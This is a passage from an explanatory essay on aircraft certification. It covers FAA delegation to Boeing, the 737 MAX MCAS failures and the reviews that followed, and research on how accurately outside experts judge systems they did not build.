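Downer also complains that the FAA hides how much it depends on trust, and rarely mentions designees in its publications. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA told a Senate inquiry that when the agency called an airline safe, there was "no gray area". Downer would like the agency to be more candid, though he concedes that experts may find it easier to make unpopular but necessary trade-offs in private.

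### Does the manufacturer want what passengers want?

If the FAA depends on people Boeing pays, Boeing may come to control the FAA. Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago developed this idea, called *regulatory capture*, in the 1970s. They argued that a powerful industry comes over time to dominate the agency that regulates it, often because the agency depends on the industry for information. Several academics have singled out the FAA as an example. Downer quotes an FAA veteran who said of the industry, "they really own the FAA".

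Successive official inquiries into the designee system largely dismissed the worry, mainly on the ground that a manufacturer has its own reasons to build safe aircraft. The history of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 supports that reasoning. After several well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, one airline took out full-page advertisements to say it owned no DC-10s. Airlines cancelled options on the aircraft, few bought its successor, and McDonnell Douglas eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer says the aircraft's bad reputation was statistically questionable, so a manufacturer may suffer even if its aircraft is no more dangerous than others.

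But this shared interest doesn't remove the need for certification. Manufacturers stake the company on each new model, and a certification delay can be enormously expensive. Shared interest works best against dangers the manufacturer already knows about, because no company wants to sell an aircraft it expects to crash. It is weaker when the manufacturer must decide whether to look for a danger it doesn't expect to find. Repeating a safety analysis late in a project is certain to take time and money, while the crash it might prevent seems very unlikely.

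Downer thinks these criticisms make little practical difference because there are few alternatives to designees. Without them, the American government would need its own engineers, as numerous and experienced as Boeing's. That is a good reason to keep using designees, but it doesn't settle how much the FAA should delegate to them or how closely it should supervise them.

### How MCAS changed during design

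On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international team of officials called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later traced how this software had developed. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, with new engines and a structure modified to hold them. Its aerodynamics meant that it might not meet the rules on how an airliner must handle in tight turns at high speed. Boeing's remedy was MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small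 wing at the tail, to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot. A version of MCAS was already flying on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new.

Under Revision C of Boeing's software requirements, MCAS worked only at high speed, and Boeing analysed what would happen if it failed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it slowed towards a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. The chairman of the review called this a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

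Boeing had reasons for not repeating the analysis. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case, so they saw no need to revise the safety assessment when they added low speeds. They had also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would bring the aircraft back into trim after each. (An aircraft is in trim when it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the column.)

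What happened next depended on the crew. FAA (2020) explained that MCAS reset each time a pilot used the electric trim switch and released it, and if the sensor reading was still false, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so any movement the pilot had not reversed added up. If each command moved it two units and the pilot took back only one, it would be five units out of place after five rounds. In the accidents, the stabiliser ended up so far out of position that the crews could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

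Boeing's estimate of how quickly pilots would respond was also weak, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Boeing assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. In those four seconds MCAS, which moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, would move it by a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to correct. But the four seconds came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The review team found no study that supported these times for ordinary flights. It did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

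The team also questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk, and saw a problem that an engineer could not have seen from the final number alone. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which means that its probability may be no more than 10⁻⁷. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in a certain range of conditions, so the system itself needed to achieve only 10⁻⁴. The team thought that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help engineers choose which conditions to test in flight, and that they should not have used it to meet a safety target.

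### What the FAA was told

FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but most did not know how it had changed. Boeing may have briefed some of them on it, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not see what those briefings contained. The documents Boeing submitted for certification would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors fed the system or how far it could move the stabiliser. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or some of the other documents it submitted.

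The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG (2020), compiled a history of the certification. The OIG found that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they did not, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the same investigation found Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes, which included a significant increase in the system's power to lower the nose.

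After early 2016, the FAA board that assessed training had less chance of learning about MCAS. A draft of the flight crew manual had described the system, but someone removed the description around the time of Revision D. Boeing had no formal process for making sure that every group of specialists agreed to such a removal. As a result, the board was not fully aware of MCAS, and the review team thought the board would not have known that anything was missing.

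The FAA received Boeing's hazard assessment when it was about to authorise its official test flights. The review team considered this much too late to influence the design. The FAA also received only a summary, while the full analysis, with important assumptions about what pilots would do, was in Boeing's internal papers. The FAA had at first planned for its own engineers to approve the system safety documents related to MCAS, but during the project it delegated that approval to Boeing.

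The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in a later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In the terms used for the three readers of the specification, the FAA had a right to wide access but had used only part of it. The rival's engineer, by contrast, would read the file if anyone gave it to her.

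### Why each piece looked acceptable

Boeing certified the MAX as a changed version of an existing aircraft. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them. But the sensors did affect MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA extend its process to parts that affect a change.

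An engineer who read about the sensors would have found assumptions about how a crew would cope if one failed. These were carried over from earlier aircraft, on which a faulty sensor could set off confusing warnings but there was no MCAS to push the nose down as well. The analysis of MCAS covered a crew dealing with an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but did not properly consider that a failed sensor might be distracting the same crew with other warnings. In both accidents the crews faced the warnings and the stabiliser movement together.

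Boeing had an analysis of combined failures across the whole aircraft, but it covered only what seemed the worst case for these sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not make it any worse, so the engineers did not revise the analysis. This reasoning was flawed because one sensor fails alone much more often than two fail together, and connecting MCAS to a single sensor had made the more common failure potentially catastrophic too. Boeing was not required to submit this internal analysis to the FAA, although European regulators had already recommended, during their own review of the aircraft, that it should be submitted.

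Splitting the description between several documents made all this harder to see, and different groups within the FAA heard about different parts. The review team believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations were not written to cover. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces pilots move with the column.

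Insiders did not connect the available information either. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He was on the design team and had access to the whole file, but like the landing-gear engineer, he depended on what others told him about parts he had not designed.

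### What the MAX shows about second-order regulation

Downer wrote in 2009 about a regulator that talked constantly with individual designees. By the time of the MAX, the FAA had given certification powers to a whole organisation within Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in it. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program. That is about 33 people in the Boeing organisation for each person in the FAA office. These figures do not count exactly the same groups as Downer's figures for 1992.

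It had also become harder for people at Boeing and the FAA to talk to each other. A Boeing designee with a question had to try to settle it inside the company first. Boeing's guidelines let him contact the FAA directly only on technical points, to help him understand an official method of showing compliance, and he then had to summarize the conversation for the company. The team also found signs that designees worked under undue pressure. An engineer with a vague worry about MCAS would have had trouble mentioning it to the FAA informally, the way Downer expected a regulator to hear of such worries.

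The case therefore supports Downer's view that a regulator needs contact with the people who build the aircraft. It gives less support to his view that the FAA could not judge the technology even with unlimited resources. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to safer design changes. Given a complete description and the time to read it, the FAA's engineers could have noticed, without years of work on the software, that it relied on one sensor and that its safety assessment described an earlier version.

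The MAX also shows that regulators must check engineers' work as well as judge the engineers themselves. Competent and honest engineers can share a mistaken assumption, and asking about their reputations won't reveal it. The MCAS failure does not look like one of Downer's "epistemic accidents", in which engineers had good reason for a belief that turned out to be wrong. The team found that Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots to deal with the hazard before trying to remove it from the design. Engineers already had standard ways to protect a system from one bad sensor, such as comparing its readings with those of another.

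The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this was regulatory capture. Over 18 months of investigation, they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The committee's senior Republicans, in a statement that appears in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, said that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-evaluated.

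The two readings are closer than they sound, because a captured agency may follow every rule if the rules let it defer to the company. One exchange fits the capture theory fairly well. The FAA had worried that the many small differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might together call for more training than Boeing planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the differences together and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016. Senate Commerce Committee investigators later concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions even during the agency's review of the redesigned aircraft after the crashes.

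But a simpler explanation for much of what went wrong with MCAS is that the FAA did not know enough to object. An agency free of industry influence would also have missed the danger if it had received the same incomplete information. Capture may help explain why the FAA did not insist on knowing more.

### The outsiders who reviewed the MAX

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in 2019, after the second MAX crash. Its chairman was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had taken part in certifying the MAX. The reviewers had no part in designing the aircraft, but almost all of them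 were competent in certifying aircraft, and they had far more access than the rival's engineer.

The review team was not entirely independent. The FAA chose the subject of the review and was one of the bodies being examined, and the European and Canadian authorities had reviewed the MAX themselves before the crashes. A mixed team has some protection against bias, since an official from Brazil or Japan has little reason to spare the FAA embarrassment. The members also did not have to agree on their recommendations.

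The team worked from about May to September and met in person for four weeks in total. Boeing and FAA staff who knew the MAX program briefed it, and its members spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents and related data held by Boeing. When they tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they noticed that the wheel pilots use to move the stabiliser by hand lacked realistic resistance. In the real aircraft, the wheel gets harder to turn as the speed rises and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. A crew practising in the simulator could therefore have found the wheel much easier to turn than a crew in trouble would.

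They warned that complying with every regulation does not guarantee safety, because the people who write regulations can't foresee every way complex systems will interact. Some Boeing engineers they spoke to described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. The FAA had very few specialists in how people and machines work together. Boeing had never marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of that kind, so nobody had designed tests of how crews would cope with it.

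They raised no concern about how the original high-speed function of MCAS worked when nothing had failed, and they judged the aircraft's certification for flight in icing conditions acceptable. They could not reach a conclusion on other points. For example, they could not work out how Boeing had shown that the autopilot complied with a current rule, given that the autopilot did not disconnect when the stall warning activated.

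Their review was limited by their expertise and by their access to information. The FAA had asked them to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but nobody on the team had the expertise, so they gave no verdict. They were qualified to examine some other matters but could not see all the information, because of American export controls and international rules on what participants in an accident investigation may disclose.

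### How much did knowing about the crashes help?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team knew that two aircraft had crashed, apparently in similar ways, and the FAA had told it to pay particular attention to MCAS. A reviewer in 2016 would have had many long documents to read and no reason to start with MCAS. The American, European and Canadian authorities had all reviewed how Boeing developed the MAX before it entered service, and all approved the aircraft. The team described its own work as a more focused supplement to those reviews, prompted by events, and did not claim that they were invalid.

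Some findings depended less on hindsight than others. Even before the crashes, a reviewer could have compared the documents and noticed that the safety assessment stopped at Revision C while the aircraft flew with Revision E. The importance of this mismatch was clear after two crashes, but it would have been harder to see beforehand. An engineer reviewing a large project may find many assessments that are slightly out of date, most of them harmless, and the manufacturer will usually have an explanation for each.

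The FAA's review of the redesigned MAX gives better evidence. This time the FAA made every finding on the changes to MCAS itself. According to the FAA, more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full time, and it took over 60,000 hours. A board of technical experts who had played no part in the original certification also checked Boeing's proposals. Most of the faults on the FAA's list were known from the accidents, such as the use of one sensor and the repeated commands. But when Boeing and the FAA analysed MCAS as a whole, they also found an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computer that a crew would have had to correct in time to land safely. Boeing changed the software so that safety after such a failure no longer depended on how fast the pilots reacted.

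Neither accident had revealed that failure. So a regulator with access and time can find a danger before it kills anyone. However, it took two crashes to make the FAA look this closely, and the agency had Boeing's help.

The examination also took a lot of work. At 2,000 hours a year each, all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would need 15 months to put in 60,000 hours, all of it on one function and the changes connected with it. Downer is surely right that the FAA could not examine a whole airliner this way. It has to choose which parts to examine, and to choose well it needs to hear early about anything new, including changes the manufacturer considers minor.

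### Delegation after the 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a company such as Boeing selects to act on the agency's behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. For critical features of an airliner's design, the FAA may not delegate its findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Under that provision, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second reaction time before letting Boeing approve the safety documents for such a feature.

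The FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed for three years the company's authority to act on its behalf. That September it announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly, so it is mainly a check on manufacturing. It is little evidence of whether the FAA now examines new designs more closely.

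Progress on design is easier to follow through the audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, which made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted all of them, but two were still open in June 2026. One was to clarify procedures for the FAA group that assesses how pilots will operate an aircraft and what training they need. The other was to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs, the problem that arose when Boeing connected MCAS to a sensor it had not changed.

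## How accurate are experts about systems they did not build?

The officials who reviewed the 737 MAX after its crashes found real faults in an aircraft they had not designed. But one successful review doesn't show how often outside experts are right. Counting crashes wouldn't show it either, because airliners fail so rarely that an engineer who called every new one safe without examining it would nearly always be right.

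Researchers have learned more by giving experts tasks whose answers are easier to check, such as predicting a measurement, designing an experiment or choosing which research to fund. These tasks involve some of the same skills as a safety review.

### Predicting when an embankment will fail

Civil engineers can test how well they predict failure by piling earth on soft ground until it gives way. Before it does, they give other engineers the soil measurements and ask how high the embankment will be when it fails. In an exercise of this kind that Hynes and Vanmarcke reported in 1976, specialists in soil and rock also gave a range around each prediction. Much like the rival company's engineer, people who make these blind predictions have to judge something from a file that others put together.

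An engineer can show how sure she is of a prediction by giving a range. Suppose she predicts that an embankment will fail at a height of 6 metres, with an even chance that the true height will be between 5.5 and 6.5 metres. If it fails at 7 metres, she has missed, but she expected to miss half the time. *Calibration* is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If she is well calibrated, about half of her even-chance ranges and nine in ten of her 90% ranges will contain the true height over many embankments. If only a fifth of her even-chance ranges contain it, she is overconfident, and anyone who relies on her should allow for larger errors than she does.

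A useful prediction has to be precise as well as well calibrated. An engineer who always said she was almost certain that an embankment would fail at a height between 1 and 50 metres might be perfectly calibrated, but her range would be too wide to help anyone design one.

Predictions about a single embankment reveal little about one engineer's calibration, and less about a group's than it might seem. If ten well-calibrated engineers each gave a range with an even chance of containing the true height, and their errors were independent, all ten would miss only about once in a thousand times. But they would all use the same soil samples, and probably similar methods. If the boreholes had missed a layer of weak clay, all ten might predict too great a height, much as one flood can disable two computer channels in the same bay. Ten people who review an aircraft from the same hazard analysis can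 also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, Van and Barends review papers on tunnels, excavations, foundations and landfills, and report that predictions made in advance are rare in this field. Almost all the papers compared measurements with calculations that engineers had made afterwards. Van and Barends say that engineers, themselves included, are satisfied if such a calculation comes within 10 to 50% of the measurement. At 50%, if a building had sunk by 100 millimetres, a calculated figure of 50 or 150 would satisfy them.

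These engineers also knew the answer when they did the calculation, so if the first result was far off, they could reconsider how stiff they had assumed the clay to be. Predictions made in advance are therefore probably less accurate. The percentages are a poor guide to accuracy for aircraft, since manufacturers choose their materials and can test them far more thoroughly than anyone can test the ground under a building. But an engineer explaining an aircraft crash also knows the outcome, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that she would have predicted the crash.

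Anyone's calibration on whole aircraft is hard to check. Suppose a reviewer says of each new airliner that she is 90% sure it has no serious undiscovered fault, but she is right only 70% of the time. She still has a one in six chance of being right about five airliners in a row, and she may not review many more than that in her career. If she claims that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, we can't tell from her record whether she is good at judging probabilities that small, for the same reason that we can't confirm them with tests.

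### What carries over from one field to another

A reviewer's skill may consist mainly of good method, which she can apply to an unfamiliar system, or mainly of knowledge about the systems she has worked on. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tried to separate the two by giving a problem about memory to four professors who specialised in memory, six who worked on social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the memory specialists had published an average of 20 works on memory, compared with 1.5 for the other professors.

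The problem was to explain why people remember a list better if they spread out their study sessions. Schunn and Anderson offered two theories. One was that people associate what they learn with their surroundings and mood, so spreading out the sessions makes it more likely that one will resemble the test conditions. The other was that the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the information.

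Participants had up to 40 minutes to test these theories by designing experiments on a computer. They could change six things, including the gap between study sessions, the delay before the memory test and the type of test. The computer then showed them simulated results from a mathematical model of memory. In this model, studying in the same surroundings each time made no difference, which counted against the theory about surroundings and mood.

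All four memory specialists concluded that this theory was wrong, while far fewer of the other participants did. The specialists also ran fewer experiments, averaging 2.8, compared with 4.8 for the other professors.

But the other professors were just as good at the general skills of running experiments. Every professor referred to the theories while designing experiments, compared with 64% of the undergraduates with higher maths scores and only 6% of the rest. Professors in both groups chose values far enough apart for an effect to show. They usually noticed when the effect of one variable depended on another, and they rarely mistook random variation for a real effect. More than a third of the undergraduates defended a conclusion about at least one theory with opinion alone, which no professor did.

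On the skills that required knowledge of memory, the other professors did no better overall than the undergraduates. The specialists knew that results often depend on the type of memory test, so they were more likely to vary it. They also always chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, because one of the theories made an important prediction about that case. The other professors often failed to do this.

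An engineer from another field might notice that a test of pilots' reactions used pilots who knew which fault was coming. But she might not know that a single failed sensor can set off several warnings at once, and that the test should include them.

In an earlier experiment described by Schunn and Anderson, Schraagen (1993) asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and another brand. Professors who did not work on taste were as systematic as those who did, and more systematic than students. But specialists rated the designs by professors outside the field much lower than those by taste researchers. The outsiders' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. The judges may have preferred designs that looked familiar, but an outside engineer's proposal to fix an aircraft could easily be impractical in the same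 way.

Experts' problem-solving methods seem to carry over less well between distant fields. In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would increase crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, spent a long time defining the problem and then proposed a few general solutions. Chemistry professors spent little time on the problem and proposed many concrete solutions, much as undergraduates did. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. Either explanation suggests that a physics professor who reads an aircraft's specification may not be able to judge its safety well.

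The evidence from Schunn and Anderson's own experiment is fairly weak because it included only ten professors, in groups of four and six. Groups that small can score alike by chance even if the populations they come from differ. To avoid missing real differences, the researchers also marked results as noteworthy when chance alone would produce them up to one time in five, rather than the usual one in twenty. All ten professors were also psychologists. Schunn and Anderson reply that the two groups attend different conferences and use many different methods, but their fields are still closer than physics and aircraft design.

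The task was also easier for outsiders than a safety review would be. Schunn and Anderson chose a problem that beginners could understand without learning jargon. The screen listed the six factors worth varying, whereas the hardest part of a hazard analysis may be thinking of something that isn't on the list.

Many psychologists would put less weight on general method. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, from the National Academies Press, attributes expertise to extensive knowledge of a field, which affects what people notice and how they interpret it. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the two views fit different kinds of problem. Many earlier studies used chess or routine exercises, where it helps to recognise a situation from experience. Scientists work on problems nobody has solved, so they can rely less on recognition. An aircraft review involves both kinds of problem. An engineer may recognise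 at once that a hose runs too close to a hot duct, but have to reason through a control system unlike any she has seen.

### Are close reviewers better informed or just biased?

The people who know most about a design are often those with the most reason to like it. The economist Danielle Li measured the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias on grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of working scientists score the grant applications, and the NIH generally funds them in order of score until the money runs out. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft of her study, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

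Scientists whom reviewers cite may also be better scientists, so comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who did not would have been misleading. Li needed to measure the quality of the applications, including those that the NIH rejected. Scientists often apply for large grants when the research is nearly finished, and publish it even if they don't get the money. Li therefore matched each application to papers that the applicant published on the same subject soon after the review, before a grant could have made any difference, and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

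Li also used a difference between members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years, while temporary members come when needed. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. Suppose a committee considers two applicants at the same meeting, and two reviewers have cited each applicant's work. Both reviewers who cited the first applicant are permanent members, and both who cited the second are temporary. There is no obvious reason for the first applicant's work to be better, but the reviewers close to her work have more influence. By comparing many such applicants, Li could estimate how much difference a close and influential reviewer made.

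She could then tell bias from knowledge by looking at which applications benefited. A reviewer who favours his own subject raises the chances of both good and bad applications in it, while one who is only better informed raises the chances of the good ones and lowers those of the bad ones. The invented figures below show how the chance of funding would change in each case.

| Application | No close reviewer | Close reviewer, only biased | Close reviewer, only better informed | Close reviewer, both |
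|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Strong | 30% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Li found that NIH committees were both biased toward applicants who were close to a permanent member and better informed about them. Bias raises the ratings of weak and strong applications by the same amount, while better information widens the gap between them. Each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. That would turn a 20% chance into about 20.6%. Committees were also better at identifying good work by these applicants, and the correlation Li used to measure this was over 50% higher for them.

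Overall, the reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants as if no influential reviewer were close to them, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), puts the loss at around 3%. In the abstract of the published study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) writes only that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harm. Because the difference is so small, bias could easily outweigh knowledge where reviewers have stronger interests or less specialist knowledge.

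Reviewers are sometimes harsher on work closer to their own, as in a blinded experiment cited in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016). Perhaps people who know a subject well notice more of what could go wrong. Li also considered that reviewers might mark down applicants they saw as competitors. Competition could similarly bias the rival company's engineer, who took no part in the design but works for a company that would gain if the aircraft failed.

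Even well-informed reviewers may be able to make only rough distinctions. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, Casadevall and colleagues found that NIH reviewers could tell applications in the top 20% from those in the bottom half. Within the top 20%, the ranking was a poor predictor of which research other scientists would later cite most. If safety reviewers are similar, they may be able to reject a bad design but unable to say which of two good designs is safer.

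Citations are a doubtful proxy for safety because they depend on what other scientists find useful or interesting, whereas an aircraft's safety doesn't depend on whether engineers like its design. A reviewer close to the work belongs to the same community as many of the people who will later cite it, so he may partly be predicting his colleagues' tastes.

The NIH reviewers differed mainly in competence, since they could all read the same application. An aircraft's designers also have more access to information than outsiders, and perhaps a stronger bias because the manufacturer pays them. We can't tell from Li's figures whether the greater access would outweigh any added bias.

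### When the design is new to everyone

Some dangers are missing from a system's safety file because nobody in the field knows about them yet. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues discuss this problem for aircraft meant to carry passengers over cities. McCormick is a retired certification specialist, and his co-authors work at NASA.

One NASA concept uses electric rotors to take off vertically and a wing to fly the rest of the way. A pilot who loses all power in an ordinary aircraft can try to glide. If this one lost all power while hovering, the pilot could not save it by taking manual control, because no human could control the lifting rotors directly. The designers rely on several batteries to guard against this, but the heat from the batteries adds a fire risk. An engineer with thirty years' experience of airliners would know a good deal about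 each part of this aircraft but would have seen very little of how the parts behave together.

McCormick and colleagues argue that hazard analysis depends on what the analysts already know. Analysts go through a system piece by piece and ask what would happen if something went wrong. An analyst who had never heard of fire might note that a fuel coupling could leak and that a nearby duct could get hot, but she would miss the danger.

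The aviation industry has learned of some dangers only through accidents. In 1988 a TACA airliner lost thrust in both engines in a storm, and engineers learned that hail affects an engine differently from rain. In 2008 a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway at Heathrow, and investigators discovered that ice from water in the fuel becomes sticky enough to block the flow at certain temperatures. The designers had missed both dangers. Before the accidents, a competent outside reviewer with the complete file would probably have missed them too, but not because someone else had designed the aircraft.

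Engineers can pass on what they learn from one aircraft's problems to people who had nothing to do with that aircraft. In *Safety expertise matters more than you might think* (2023), Graydon describes an analysis in which engineers divide an aircraft into zones and examine each with a checklist based largely on past problems. One item is where water can drain or collect. In 2008, a galley sink overflowed on a Boeing 747 near Bangkok and ruined all four generator control units, which were close together underneath it. An engineer who has read about this can look for the same arrangement in the drawings of any other aircraft. Civil aviation investigators publish detailed accident reports, so outsiders can learn many of these lessons without a manufacturer's help.

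McCormick and colleagues doubt that a company can make up for missing experience by hiring very clever people. They know of no evidence that people who do well in academic tests make the best safety engineers, and they point out that universities mostly teach how systems behave when nothing is wrong. But experience can mislead engineers about a new kind of system. For example, they often have to add weight to make a bridge safer, but they can often make software safer by removing code.

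This is compatible with Schunn and Anderson's finding that good method carries over, though it sounds more pessimistic. McCormick and colleagues want engineers to test a new system under as many combinations of conditions as they can, and to use surprising results to decide what to test next. The social psychologists in Schunn and Anderson's experiment had much of the skill this takes, but they didn't know which conditions mattered, and nobody fully knows that about a truly new aircraft.

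Experts sometimes disagree about a new design because they have learned from different private records. For example, some engineers insist that critical software needs a separately designed backup, while others say such backups are expensive and add more things that can fail. Graydon says much of the debate rests on experience with limited evidence, a lot of it confidential to particular companies. Two equally competent engineers may therefore disagree because each has seen failures that the other has not. It might help if their companies let them compare records, but more training would not settle the matter.

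McCormick and colleagues argue from cases and did not measure how often experts miss dangers. A list of accidents leaves out the hazards that engineers noticed in time, so it can make experts look worse than they are. The cases do show that insiders and regulators can both miss the same serious danger. Soon after Boeing's 787 entered service, its new lithium-ion batteries caught fire twice, and the fleet was grounded while Boeing reworked the design. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the people who designed or approved the batteries did not understand them well enough.

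They recommend trying new technology first where a failure would do less harm, such as on an unmanned crop sprayer over an empty field. They also want designers to keep a log of their assumptions and shortcuts. They intend the log mainly for the project team, but it could help an outside reviewer even more, because she wasn't there for the decisions that the finished documents leave out.

### How to use the rival's engineer

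If the manufacturer opens its file to the rival's engineer, these studies suggest she is probably well placed to judge whether a test could have revealed the danger it was meant to rule out, and whether the conclusions follow from the results. She should also be good at spotting known hazards in parts that resemble those she has worked on. If she proposes a change to an unfamiliar system, someone who works on that kind of system should check that it is practical.

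The design team should take part in the review because it probably knows things that an outside expert doesn't, but it should not have the final word. Li's results give some support to listening to people close to the work, even when they are biased. They don't support letting those people decide alone, because the committees Li studied also included reviewers who were not close to the work.

The manufacturer could also borrow from the embankment exercise by asking the rival's engineer and its own designers, before each major test, to write down the result they expect, with a range. They might predict the load at which a wing will break, or how long airline pilots will take to deal with a failed sensor. If the results keep falling outside one person's ranges, the others have reason to trust that person's confidence less. If they fall outside everybody's, the design is probably less familiar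 than any of them thought, and the manufacturer should test it more before anyone calls it safe.

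## Is it easier to show that a system is dangerous than that it is safe?

Suppose the rival company's engineer reads the manufacturer's file and says the airliner is unsafe, and an equally capable engineer reads the same file and says he can find nothing wrong. Many people would give the first engineer's opinion more weight, because she needs only one fatal flaw to be right, while he has to be right about every way the aircraft could fail, including ways neither of them has thought of.

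That reasoning assumes she has found a real flaw. Critics also raise false alarms, and the value of a warning depends on how often they do.

### One flaw is enough

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same asymmetry in computer security. A thief who guesses a password shows that it was insecure, but no observation can show that a password is secure, because somebody may guess it later.

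Aircraft differ a little because the manufacturer claims only that catastrophic failures are rarer than some target, not that they never happen. A flaw refutes that claim only if it makes such failures more common than the target. The Boeing 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor did so, however good the rest of the aircraft was. A flaw that matters only if three unrelated parts break in the same minute might cause too few failures to refute the claim.

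Competent reviewers can miss even a simple flaw that a single test then reveals. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said its engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces" in the design and again in four engineering reviews.

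Herley also points out that if nothing can prove a password secure, a critic who calls it insecure can't be proved wrong. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, and a critic could still say that trouble was coming. An engineer who calls an aircraft dangerous, without saying how or how often it will fail, can't be proved wrong either. If she says it crashes on about one flight in 100,000, people can test the claim. At that rate, the chance of a million flights without a crash is only about one in 22,000.

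### What a critic can find without the file

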